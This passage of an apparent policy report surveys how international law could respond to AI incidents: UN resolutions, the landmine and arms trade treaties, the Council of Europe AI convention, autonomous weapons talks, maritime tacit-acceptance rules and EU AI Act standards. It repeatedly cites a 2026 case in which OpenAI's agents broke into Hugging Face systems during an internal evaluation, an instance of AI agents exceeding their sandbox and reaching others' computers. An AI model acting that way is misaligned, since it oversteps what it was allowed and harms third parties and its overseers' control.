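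In autumn 2026, Russia proposed its own draft on supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the draft excluded military uses, opposed control of AI by a few countries and companies, and called for wider access for developing nations. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives 47.

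Many opponents objected to the procedure rather than the aim. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand raised mainly procedural concerns. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted for the text but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

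The draft won 58 per cent of the votes for or against, enough for an ordinary resolution but short of the two thirds needed for a recommendation on peace and security. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that international work on AI has mostly produced non-binding commitments, with governments keeping control of the agenda and the decisions. The Assembly's record fits this description.

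### Could the Assembly investigate an AI incident?

Neither AI forum could properly investigate an AI incident under its present mandate. The scientific panel could assess what researchers and companies had published, such as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, but it has no right to obtain unpublished logs or test the model involved. An annual report would also usually come too late to guide an emergency response. The Global Dialogue could let affected governments compare their experiences. An incident involving armed forces would fall outside both mandates.

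The Assembly could create a separate inquiry, and its work on chemical weapons offers a useful model. In 1987 it asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of possible chemical or biological attacks that any member brought to his attention. He can draw on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. In 2013 a team under this mechanism confirmed the use of sarin near Damascus. The team had no mandate to name the attacker, and it needed the Syrian government's agreement to enter the country.

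A standing mechanism for AI could similarly keep a list of experts ready to examine a victim's network within days. After the intrusion into the Australian government portal, Australia could have asked them to compare its records with those of other affected organisations. The Assembly could also ask OpenAI, through the United States, to preserve its logs and let the experts question its engineers. The company might agree. If it refused and the United States did not compel it, the experts would have to work from the victims' records, much as the Hungary committee had to rely on refugees.

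## Treaties made by willing states: landmines, the arms trade and AI

The General Assembly can only recommend rules, but willing states can bind themselves by treaty, and other states cannot stop them. Twice, governments that wanted tighter weapons controls were negotiating in forums where a single objection could block a text. They moved the negotiations elsewhere and completed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Some of the most powerful military states stayed out of both.

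### The landmine ban leaves Geneva

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, and it can kill civilians decades after a war. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, already limited the use of mines, and in 1995 and 1996 its parties met to strengthen the rules by consensus. On 3 May 1996 they agreed in Geneva that anti-personnel mines must be detectable and that many must self-destruct after a time, but they did not ban the mines.

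Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa that October. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them with an invitation to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty. The United States at first preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that included Russia and China but also worked by consensus. The Conference never began negotiating on mines.

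Austria wrote the first draft of the Mine Ban Treaty, and governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States joined the talks late. It asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, another for mines that protected its anti-tank weapons, and a delay before the main duties applied. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals. Delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September without a vote. Because the rules allowed one, the United States could get its changes only by persuading other governments, not by holding out.

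In Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed the treaty, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it. Its parties may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. Britain and France joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

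Those five countries did accept the weaker CCW rules of 1996. The consensus forum therefore placed modest duties on the main military powers, while other countries agreed to a full ban through the Ottawa process. Governments that leave a blocked forum to negotiate elsewhere can still use it for whatever its members will accept.

### Three objections to the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty began in the General Assembly, which voted in 2006 to explore common rules for arms exports. The United States cast the only vote against. In 2009 a new American administration agreed to negotiate if the conference worked by consensus. The first conference failed in July 2012 when the United States asked for more time and Russia supported the request.

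A second conference met in New York in March 2013. By its last day, 28 March, the United States had accepted the text, but Iran, North Korea and Syria objected and blocked its adoption. The sponsors had prepared for this, and the General Assembly resolution that convened the conference had also scheduled a report back to the Assembly as soon as possible afterwards. On 2 April, the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia, China and India were among those that abstained.

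The treaty moved quickly to the Assembly because its text was already complete after more than six years of work. The vote opened the treaty for signature but did not bind any state. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, after 50 ratifications. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. Russia has never signed, and China joined in 2020.

The negotiators also made the treaty easier to amend than it had been to adopt. If the parties cannot reach consensus on an amendment, they can adopt it by a three-quarters vote, but it binds only the parties that accept it.

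### What happened outside the treaties

Landmines provide the best evidence that such treaties influence non-members. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In recent years Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by organisations that campaign for the ban, has counted about a dozen. Egypt, Israel and the United States are among those that stopped without joining the treaty. Open trade in the mines between governments nearly disappeared. Recorded casualties, including those from other explosive remnants of war, fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 10 a day in 2013.

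The treaty did not cause all of this. The United States halted exports in 1992 and Russia restricted them in 1994, before the Ottawa process began, and American forces had not used these mines on a large scale since the 1991 Gulf War. The campaign that produced the treaty had probably already changed some governments' policies. The treaty's effect is clearer in 2014, when the United States promised to follow its main rules everywhere except the Korean peninsula. But a state that follows a treaty without joining it can stop whenever its government chooses. A later administration cancelled the policy in 2020, another restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the ban.

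War has weakened the ban further. Russia has laid mines on a very large scale in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them against its opponents. Casualties have risen well above the 2013 level.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. They said they needed every available means to deter a Russian attack. Under Article 20 a withdrawal takes effect after six months, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. A state at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine could not leave for this reason and instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for.

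The withdrawals from the landmine treaty are strong evidence against relying on a treaty that a dangerous neighbour has not joined. Finland, one of the states that withdrew, had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines. Russia's refusal to join led some members to leave, whereas supporters had hoped the treaty would influence the states outside it. More than 160 states remain, but most do not face a similar threat.

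The Arms Trade Treaty has produced fewer visible results. It bans exports that a government knows would be used for genocide or certain war crimes, and requires governments to assess other risks before they approve a sale. Britain joined the treaty but still licensed weapons for Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. In 2019 an English court held that ministers had not properly assessed whether earlier Saudi attacks broke the laws of war. The government made a new assessment and resumed licensing in 2020. If the treaty restrained its members so loosely, it probably had little effect on Russia, which has not joined.

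### Can a treaty work without the main powers?

Critics say a treaty achieves little if the states with the most weapons stay out, because the states that join may be giving up weapons they hardly needed. Supporters reply that a ban can stigmatize a weapon, shrink its market, and create a treaty that other states can join later.

China's accession to the Arms Trade Treaty supports the last point, although it took seven years. Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, illustrate the market argument. Governments banned them in 2008 through another process outside the CCW. The United States did not join the ban, but the American manufacturer Textron stopped making the weapons in 2016. Norway's state pension fund had already excluded the company from its investments, orders had fallen, and Textron said the political climate made sales harder to approve. The ban had less effect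 on the American government, which sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023.

The market argument is the most likely to hold for AI. A treaty without the United States and China would include hardly any of the leading developers but many of their customers. Its parties could agree to admit a model to their markets only if the developer had tested it, kept logs and promised to report incidents. A company might then follow the same rules everywhere to avoid keeping two sets of procedures.

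A rule about products on sale would reach only companies that wanted to sell. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so such a rule would not have covered the break-in unless it also applied to how the company developed and tested its models. Customers also need AI products more than armies needed landmines, and the United States could respond to the rule by threatening trade penalties.

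Stigma would probably be much weaker against AI than against landmines. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of children maimed by mines, and generals could usually find other weapons. Millions of people use AI models at work and find them helpful. A narrower stigma, against a company that hid an incident or a government that helped the company, is more plausible. Having states join later would help least in an emergency, because China took seven years to join the Arms Trade Treaty, and a developer could release many generations of models in that time.

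Proposals for treaties on frontier AI (the most capable systems) differ in how they deal with major powers that do not join. The European Parliament has called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* in *The Brussels Times*.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have already written one treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, spent two years on it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

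The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification as of late October 2026. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed the convention, but China and Russia have not. France has not signed separately, but the European Union has, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the Union's ratification on 15 May.

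The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article. The European Union is not a member, so three member states and one more signatory still have to ratify. The convention would then enter into force after a wait of at least three months, in April 2027 if the last of them ratified in December 2026.

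The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments signal support for AI rules based on human rights. But a state that signs a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before deciding whether to ratify. The United States could end that duty by announcing that it will not ratify, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

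The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) sets broad duties. Parties must ensure adequate transparency and oversight, and accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will rely mainly on its own AI Act. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty.

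Three exemptions in Article 3 matter for an AI incident:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law.
- Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

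The Hugging Face break-in would test the third exemption. An internal evaluation looks like exempt research, but if its agents can reach other people's computers, especially a hospital's, it arguably has the potential to interfere with those people's rights. The research exemption does not remove the general duty in Article 25 to exchange useful information about AI's effects on rights, including risks found in research. But that duty applies only "as appropriate" and has no deadline, so it could not ensure prompt warning of an incident.

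The clauses on amendments and disputes would make it hard to turn the convention into a stronger treaty after an incident. Article 28 requires the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers to approve an amendment and every party to accept it before it takes effect. If the United States ratified the convention, it could block any amendment by doing nothing. Under Article 29 parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, so one party cannot take another to court without the other's agreement.

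Willing parties could get around the amendment rule by writing a separate protocol on incident reporting, since the preamble says that further instruments may supplement the convention. The protocol would bind only those who joined it, and a reluctant party could not stop the others from signing, so they would not have to wait for the United States.

### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

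Talks on autonomous weapons are still taking place under the CCW, the forum that supporters of the landmine ban left. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that not all such weapons use AI and that many military drones are not autonomous. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether they need their own binding treaty, which would probably be a new protocol to the CCW.

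The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and still works by consensus. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November was the last realistic chance to start negotiations on time. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

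Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the text through the week of negotiations. His account explains well how a large majority achieved so little, though he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, the usual way to mark disagreement over wording.

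The majority then gave way in stages. On Friday the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions". The text initially kept a presumption that this instrument would be a protocol, but that was then dropped. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

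The conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road". The text supports Fihn's view more, because the consensus rule lets Russia or the United States object again in 2028 to the instrument's content and legal status.

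Diplomats said Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. China expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, but it did not have to show how far it would go because Russia's objection was enough to block it.

The CCW's parties have not banned or restricted another type of weapon since the mine rules of 1996, and the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were both made outside it. The parties did adopt a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after wars, so Antena 3 slightly overstates the case when it reports that the CCW has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

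Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now copy either earlier route. A government could invite willing states to negotiate under a two-thirds rule, as Canada did five months after a disappointing result in the CCW. Or supporters could use the General Assembly, where 163 states in the disarmament committee backed a call in autumn 2026 to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly acted within days on the arms trade, but it could not do so here because there is no finished treaty to vote on. The CCW's experts have agreed on some possible elements, which would save time.

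The new two-year mandate makes it harder to move negotiations out of the CCW, since a hesitant government can say that the CCW should have until 2028 to finish. A treaty made elsewhere would also lack at least some of the countries that build the most advanced weapons. Stigma might have more effect on these weapons than on civilian AI, particularly on machines that target people. Market pressure would have less effect than on civilian AI, because the United States and Russia make such weapons for their own forces.

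## Technical rules that bind without a new treaty

Some treaties let their members update detailed rules without waiting for every government to ratify the change. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used such a procedure to introduce security rules for ships and ports worldwide in under three years. Two later attempts to update technical rules, on telecommunications and health emergencies, went ahead without the United States. AI has no treaty of this kind, but expert committees are writing AI standards, and the European Union has begun to give them legal effect in its market.

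### How the ship security code took effect

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). In November 2001 the IMO's members called for a review of the organisation's measures against terrorism. A conference followed in London from 9 to 13 December 2002. The OSCE, a European security organisation, reports that 109 of the treaty's parties attended. The conference adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code and amended SOLAS to make the first part compulsory.

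The code covers most large ships on international voyages and the ports that serve them. Ships and ports need security plans. Each ship also needs a security officer and a certificate from its flag state, the country whose flag it flies. Governments set one of three security levels, and the IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security* explains that the highest should apply only while a specific threat or incident lasts.

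An earlier version of SOLAS, from 1960, required two thirds of the parties to accept each amendment formally. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none collected enough acceptances to enter into force. The 1974 treaty therefore introduced tacit acceptance for its technical chapters. It works in four steps:

1. **Adoption.** The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, enlarged to include every party to SOLAS, adopts an amendment by two thirds of the parties present and voting. A special conference can do the same.
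2. **Objection period.** The IMO sends the text to all parties. They have two years to object, though the same two-thirds majority can shorten the period to as little as one year.
3. **The count.** The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. Otherwise it counts as accepted. The legal database i-law reproduces these thresholds.
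4. **Entry into force.** Six months later, the amendment binds every party except those that objected.

The London conference set the acceptance date at 1 January 2004, so the code took effect on 1 July 2004, according to Steamship Mutual's *IMO Adopts Comprehensive Maritime Security Measures* (2002). This was less than 19 months after adoption, whereas Article 3 bis, the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft, took fourteen years. Slow ratification could not delay the code, because under tacit acceptance a government that does nothing is treated as accepting the rule.

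The permanent members of the Security Council had no special power to stop the code. SOLAS had nearly 150 parties, so blocking it would have taken objections from about 50 governments. The tonnage rule favoured countries with large ship registries. Panama's had about a fifth of the world's tonnage at the time, while the United States' had only a few per cent. But tacit acceptance does not apply to the treaty's main articles, so governments cannot use it to change the amendment procedure.

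### Ports could turn ships away

Some flag states attract shipowners by being lenient, so the code would have achieved little if only flag states had checked compliance. The 2002 amendments also let the country where a ship docks check it. Before a ship arrives, port officials can ask for its certificate, its security level and its last ten port calls. If they have clear grounds to believe the ship does not comply, they can inspect, delay or detain it. They may expel it or refuse it entry only if it poses an immediate threat they cannot remove any other way. The shipowner can claim compensation for undue delay.

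The record of earlier port calls also put pressure on ports. If a ship had visited a port without a security plan, its shipping line could expect extra checks at the next port, so shipping lines had a reason to avoid ports without plans.

These checks also made objecting to the code less useful. A flag state that objected would have stayed legally exempt, but other countries could generally still set conditions for ships entering their ports. The objecting state's shipowners might then have moved to another flag.

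The United States led the push for the code. In November 2002, before the London conference opened, Congress had passed a port security law that let American authorities refuse ships from poorly protected foreign ports. Other governments could expect American controls whatever they decided in London, and they probably preferred common rules. The code therefore shows how fast tacit acceptance can work when a permanent member wants a rule, but it does not show how to make a rule that a permanent member opposes.

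The code also benefited from a shock that every government understood. UN News' *Strict new UN-sponsored maritime anti-terrorism measures come into force* (2004) links the code directly to the 2001 attacks and calls it the first internationally agreed regulatory framework on maritime security.

### The telecommunication rules of 2012

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN specialised agency, tried in 2012 to revise a 1988 treaty on how telephone and data networks in different countries work together. The ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* reports that 151 member states attended the meeting, which ran from 3 to 14 December. Much of the agenda was routine. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment company Cisco, list mobile roaming, numbering and fraud among the subjects.

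The dispute was about the internet. According to an editorial by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, the United States feared that new definitions could extend the treaty from public telephone companies to private networks, and that other changes would encourage governments to regulate content. It also opposed a non-binding resolution giving all governments "an equal role and responsibility" in running the internet, the German broadcaster DW reports. Russia and China supported the revised treaty.

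ITU conferences normally avoid votes, but on 13 December delegates voted 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, to add a sentence on every state's right of access to international telecommunication services. IP-Watch (2012), a news service on intellectual property and technology policy, reports that the vote ended both the debate and the chance of wide agreement. Only 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign did so.

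The other 55, including the United States, Japan and the European Union's members, could keep to the 1988 rules. The new treaty took effect in January 2015, so countries now follow different versions. The majority won its vote but could not bind the states that refused to sign, including the United States, where most of the largest internet companies are based. A majority that voted through AI rules over American opposition would have the same problem.

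### The health amendments of 2024

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a form of tacit acceptance for the International Health Regulations, its binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. An amendment takes effect for every party that does not reject it by a deadline. States that reject it exempt only themselves, however many they are, whereas at the IMO a large enough minority can block an amendment for everyone.

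In June 2024, WHO members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus. The amendments created a new category, the "pandemic emergency", for the most serious outbreaks, according to New India Abroad (2025). The United States, under a new administration, rejected them on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a release from the American health department, noted that they would otherwise have bound the country even though it was leaving the WHO. Italy also rejected them, according to the Italian news agency 9colonne. They took effect for most other members that September.

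The health department wrongly claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns, which it can only recommend. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected more generally that the changes "risk unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy", according to The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*. The mistake about lockdowns had no legal effect, because a government does not have to justify a rejection.

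The United States faced little consequence for rejecting the health amendments, because other countries had no practical way to penalise it. But a shipowner without a security certificate risked losing access to ports. If governments ever agree on an AI treaty with tacit acceptance, they could give its parties a similar power, for example to keep uncertified models off their markets. The United States and China would still have to join the treaty before amendments could bind them simply because they hadn't objected.

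### Who writes AI standards

A technical standard describes an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product or managing a risk. It is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurance policy requires it. Three groups of organisations write most of the formal international and European standards on AI.

The first is SC 42, a joint committee set up in 2017 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and IEC are private organisations in which each country has one national standards body. Experts nominated by these bodies write a draft, and the bodies then comment and vote on it, with one vote per country. A draft passes the main vote if two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A standard usually takes about three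 years from proposal to publication.

China's vote in ISO belongs to a government agency, but the American vote belongs to the American National Standards Institute, a private body that gathers the views of companies, government agencies and others. If the White House opposed a standard that American industry supported, the institute would have to decide between them.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risk. It does not limit an AI model's capabilities.

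Governments have more control at the ITU, which also writes technical standards, called recommendations. Companies can join and help with drafting. A purely technical recommendation can pass in about two months if nobody raises a serious objection. But if a recommendation has implications for policy or regulation, as a rule on reporting AI incidents almost certainly would, member states decide, and one delegation can block it at the approval meeting.

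In Europe, the main bodies are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies from 34 countries, including Britain and Turkey but not the United States or China. American and Chinese companies can take part through their European subsidiaries. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from CEN and CENELEC, says the joint AI committee, JTC 21, has participants from businesses, research, consumer groups and other organisations in more than 20 countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive, attends the working groups and assesses the drafts, but national bodies vote on the final text.

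JTC 21 can also turn an ISO/IEC text into a European standard. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes how a European draft on quality management overtook ISO/IEC draft 24970, which was also going through the committee. The ISO/IEC draft covers how AI systems keep logs, which investigators would need after an incident.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A government can order companies to follow a standard, as China has done since September 2025 with a national standard on labelling AI-generated content.

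The European Union's method is less direct. Its product laws set general requirements, and the Commission asks European standards bodies to write the technical detail. The Commission reviews their work and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission described this process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), applies the presumption to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models.

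A company may use a method other than the harmonised standard, but it must then show that its method satisfies the law. Most companies will probably find the standard cheaper. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

Trade law can also give weight to an international standard. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their product rules on relevant international standards where these exist. A member can depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety. If its rule follows an international standard, the rule is presumed to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade.

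Peru used this obligation against the European Communities, the EU's predecessor, in a dispute over sardines. European law allowed only one species of fish to be sold under that name, but a voluntary international food standard allowed others, including a species caught off Peru. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body judged the binding European law against that standard and ruled for Peru.

The WTO rule would help less after an AI incident. A country must take account of international standards if it regulates AI, but the rule does not require it to regulate. The rule also covers only goods, and the rules for services are weaker. It would apply to an AI-controlled medical device but probably not to a model that customers use over the internet, which is more like a service.

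The rule could also work against a country that wanted strict controls. If ISO and IEC adopted a weak standard on testing AI products, the United States could challenge a stricter European requirement for departing from it. The United States would first have to show that the weak standard was good enough to achieve Europe's aims, since the Appellate Body put that burden on the complaining country in the sardine case. The losing government could often leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

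Governments can set technical rules through procurement without a trade case and often without new legislation. A health ministry could require its hospitals to buy AI systems only from companies that meet a certain standard and keep logs. The contracts would bind suppliers to these terms. The effect would depend on how much the ministry buys and whether it has another supplier.

Insurers can also add pressure to comply. Shipowners' insurers commonly require valid safety and security certificates for cover, so a shipowner who ignored the security code risked losing insurance as well as access to ports. AI insurers could demand independent tests. But insurers have much less experience with AI losses than with shipwrecks, so they would find it harder to judge which tests reduce the risk.

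### From Article 17 to a market ban

Under the EU AI Act, a legal requirement can become a technical rule and then a condition for selling in Europe. Article 17, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement, to have a documented quality management system. This must include procedures for design, testing and data, and a plan for monitoring the AI system after sale.

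In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on this and other duties by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their slides give August 2026 as the new deadline, while European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The later date is more plausible, because the Commission revised its request only in mid-2025. Most of the standards were not ready by either date.

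The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to be ready. Public consultation on the draft opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2025), and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a description of the British edition, lists changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents among its subjects. (The EU's reporting duties themselves come from other articles of the AI Act.)

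Suppose an American company sells a system that controls safety functions in European power grids. If the company follows EN 18286, regulators will presume that it complies with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. After a blackout, a national regulator might find that the company had skipped tests its own procedures required. Under Article 79, the regulator could then order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days (ai-act-law.eu).

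If the company did not act, the regulator could provisionally ban the system in its own country and notify the others, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. The ban would count as justified unless another authority objected within three months. If one did, the Commission would have to decide whether to uphold it, normally within six months of the notification. If the Commission upheld the ban, every member state would have to restrict the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*.

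This sequence is not yet available for Article 17, because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a company can use EN 18286 to prepare, but no regulator can ban its system for breaching Article 17.

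ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission originally proposed to make the starting date depend on whether standards and other support were ready. The proposal also set latest starting dates, so the committees could not have delayed the law forever. The fixed dates in the final law remove the uncertainty about timing, but the rules may start before all the standards are finished.

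### General-purpose models and internal tests

The agents in the 2026 incidents ran on general-purpose models, which the AI Act covers in a separate chapter. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. Companies can follow a code of practice that the Commission has endorsed, but only a harmonised standard gives them the presumption of conformity.

The Commission can act without a standard. It gained full enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. It may request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The July amendments also widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the act, over some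 systems built on general-purpose models. Mondaq compares these powers, which include inspections and daily penalties, with those of competition regulators.

The Hugging Face break-in would be a difficult case under the AI Act, as it would be under the Council of Europe's convention. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was exempt because it had meant to isolate the agents, while a regulator could reply that the agents had acted on real systems. OpenAI's argument would be weaker if the model involved was already on sale in Europe.

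A developer can also give up the European market or part of it. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new version of its Llama models in the EU because it found the rules too unpredictable. European customers lost access, but Meta could still develop the model and sell it elsewhere. A market ban is a strong threat only to a company that values its European sales more than the freedom it would lose by complying.

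### Would this be quick enough after an incident?

Writing a new standard after an incident would be slow. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the Commission's request to legal effect. The ship security code took effect about two years and ten months after the attacks that prompted it, even with strong American support and a well-established treaty.

The committees can move faster once they have a draft. Prickett reports that CEN and CENELEC announced measures in October 2025 to speed up their work. The quality management standard then went from public consultation to the close of its final vote in less than eight months. The Commission needed another three months to review and cite the adopted text. If a committee already had a nearly finished standard on keeping logs or isolating agents during tests, an incident could prompt its members to complete it within a year.

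The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline. These create the same presumption of conformity. The Commission must consult other bodies first, but it does not have to wait for experts from more than 20 countries to agree. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules instead, perhaps because companies would have had little time to adapt to requirements written in a hurry.

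Enforcing an existing rule is much faster. A regulator can give a company 15 working days to correct or withdraw a system, and a public hospital can suspend a purchase on the day of an incident. But these measures protect only one market or buyer and place no duty on the American or Chinese government. Standards would therefore be most useful if governments completed them before an incident and had the power to enforce them afterwards.

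### How large countries can stall a committee

Standards committees can cause delay without intending to. The slides from CEN and CENELEC attribute the late AI standards to difficult technical subjects, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. This is plausible because these were the first standards of their kind. Such ordinary causes of delay also make obstruction hard to detect, since a participant who wants to delay a text can raise the same technical objections as one who wants to improve it.

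ISO and IEC do not require unanimity. They define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. One country cannot defeat a standard in the final vote, but its experts can submit hundreds of comments that the others must address. A committee will also hesitate to publish an AI standard that the companies with most of the leading models intend to ignore. At the ITU, a single opposing government can block a recommendation on policy.

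In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use a Chinese encryption standard called WAPI. The American government objected that this would shut out foreign companies and ignore an established international standard, and China suspended the requirement in 2004. China had a large market and a finished standard, but in 2006 the national members of ISO and IEC voted down WAPI as an international standard and accepted a rival text from an American-based engineering association.

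Governments can disrupt a committee without voting. In 2019 the United States restricted technology exports to the Chinese company Huawei. Some American companies then stopped contributing to committees in which Huawei took part, because they feared a technical discussion might count as an export. The American government changed its rules in 2020 to allow such work. New controls on AI technology could similarly disrupt SC 42, where American and Chinese experts have to discuss testing methods in detail.

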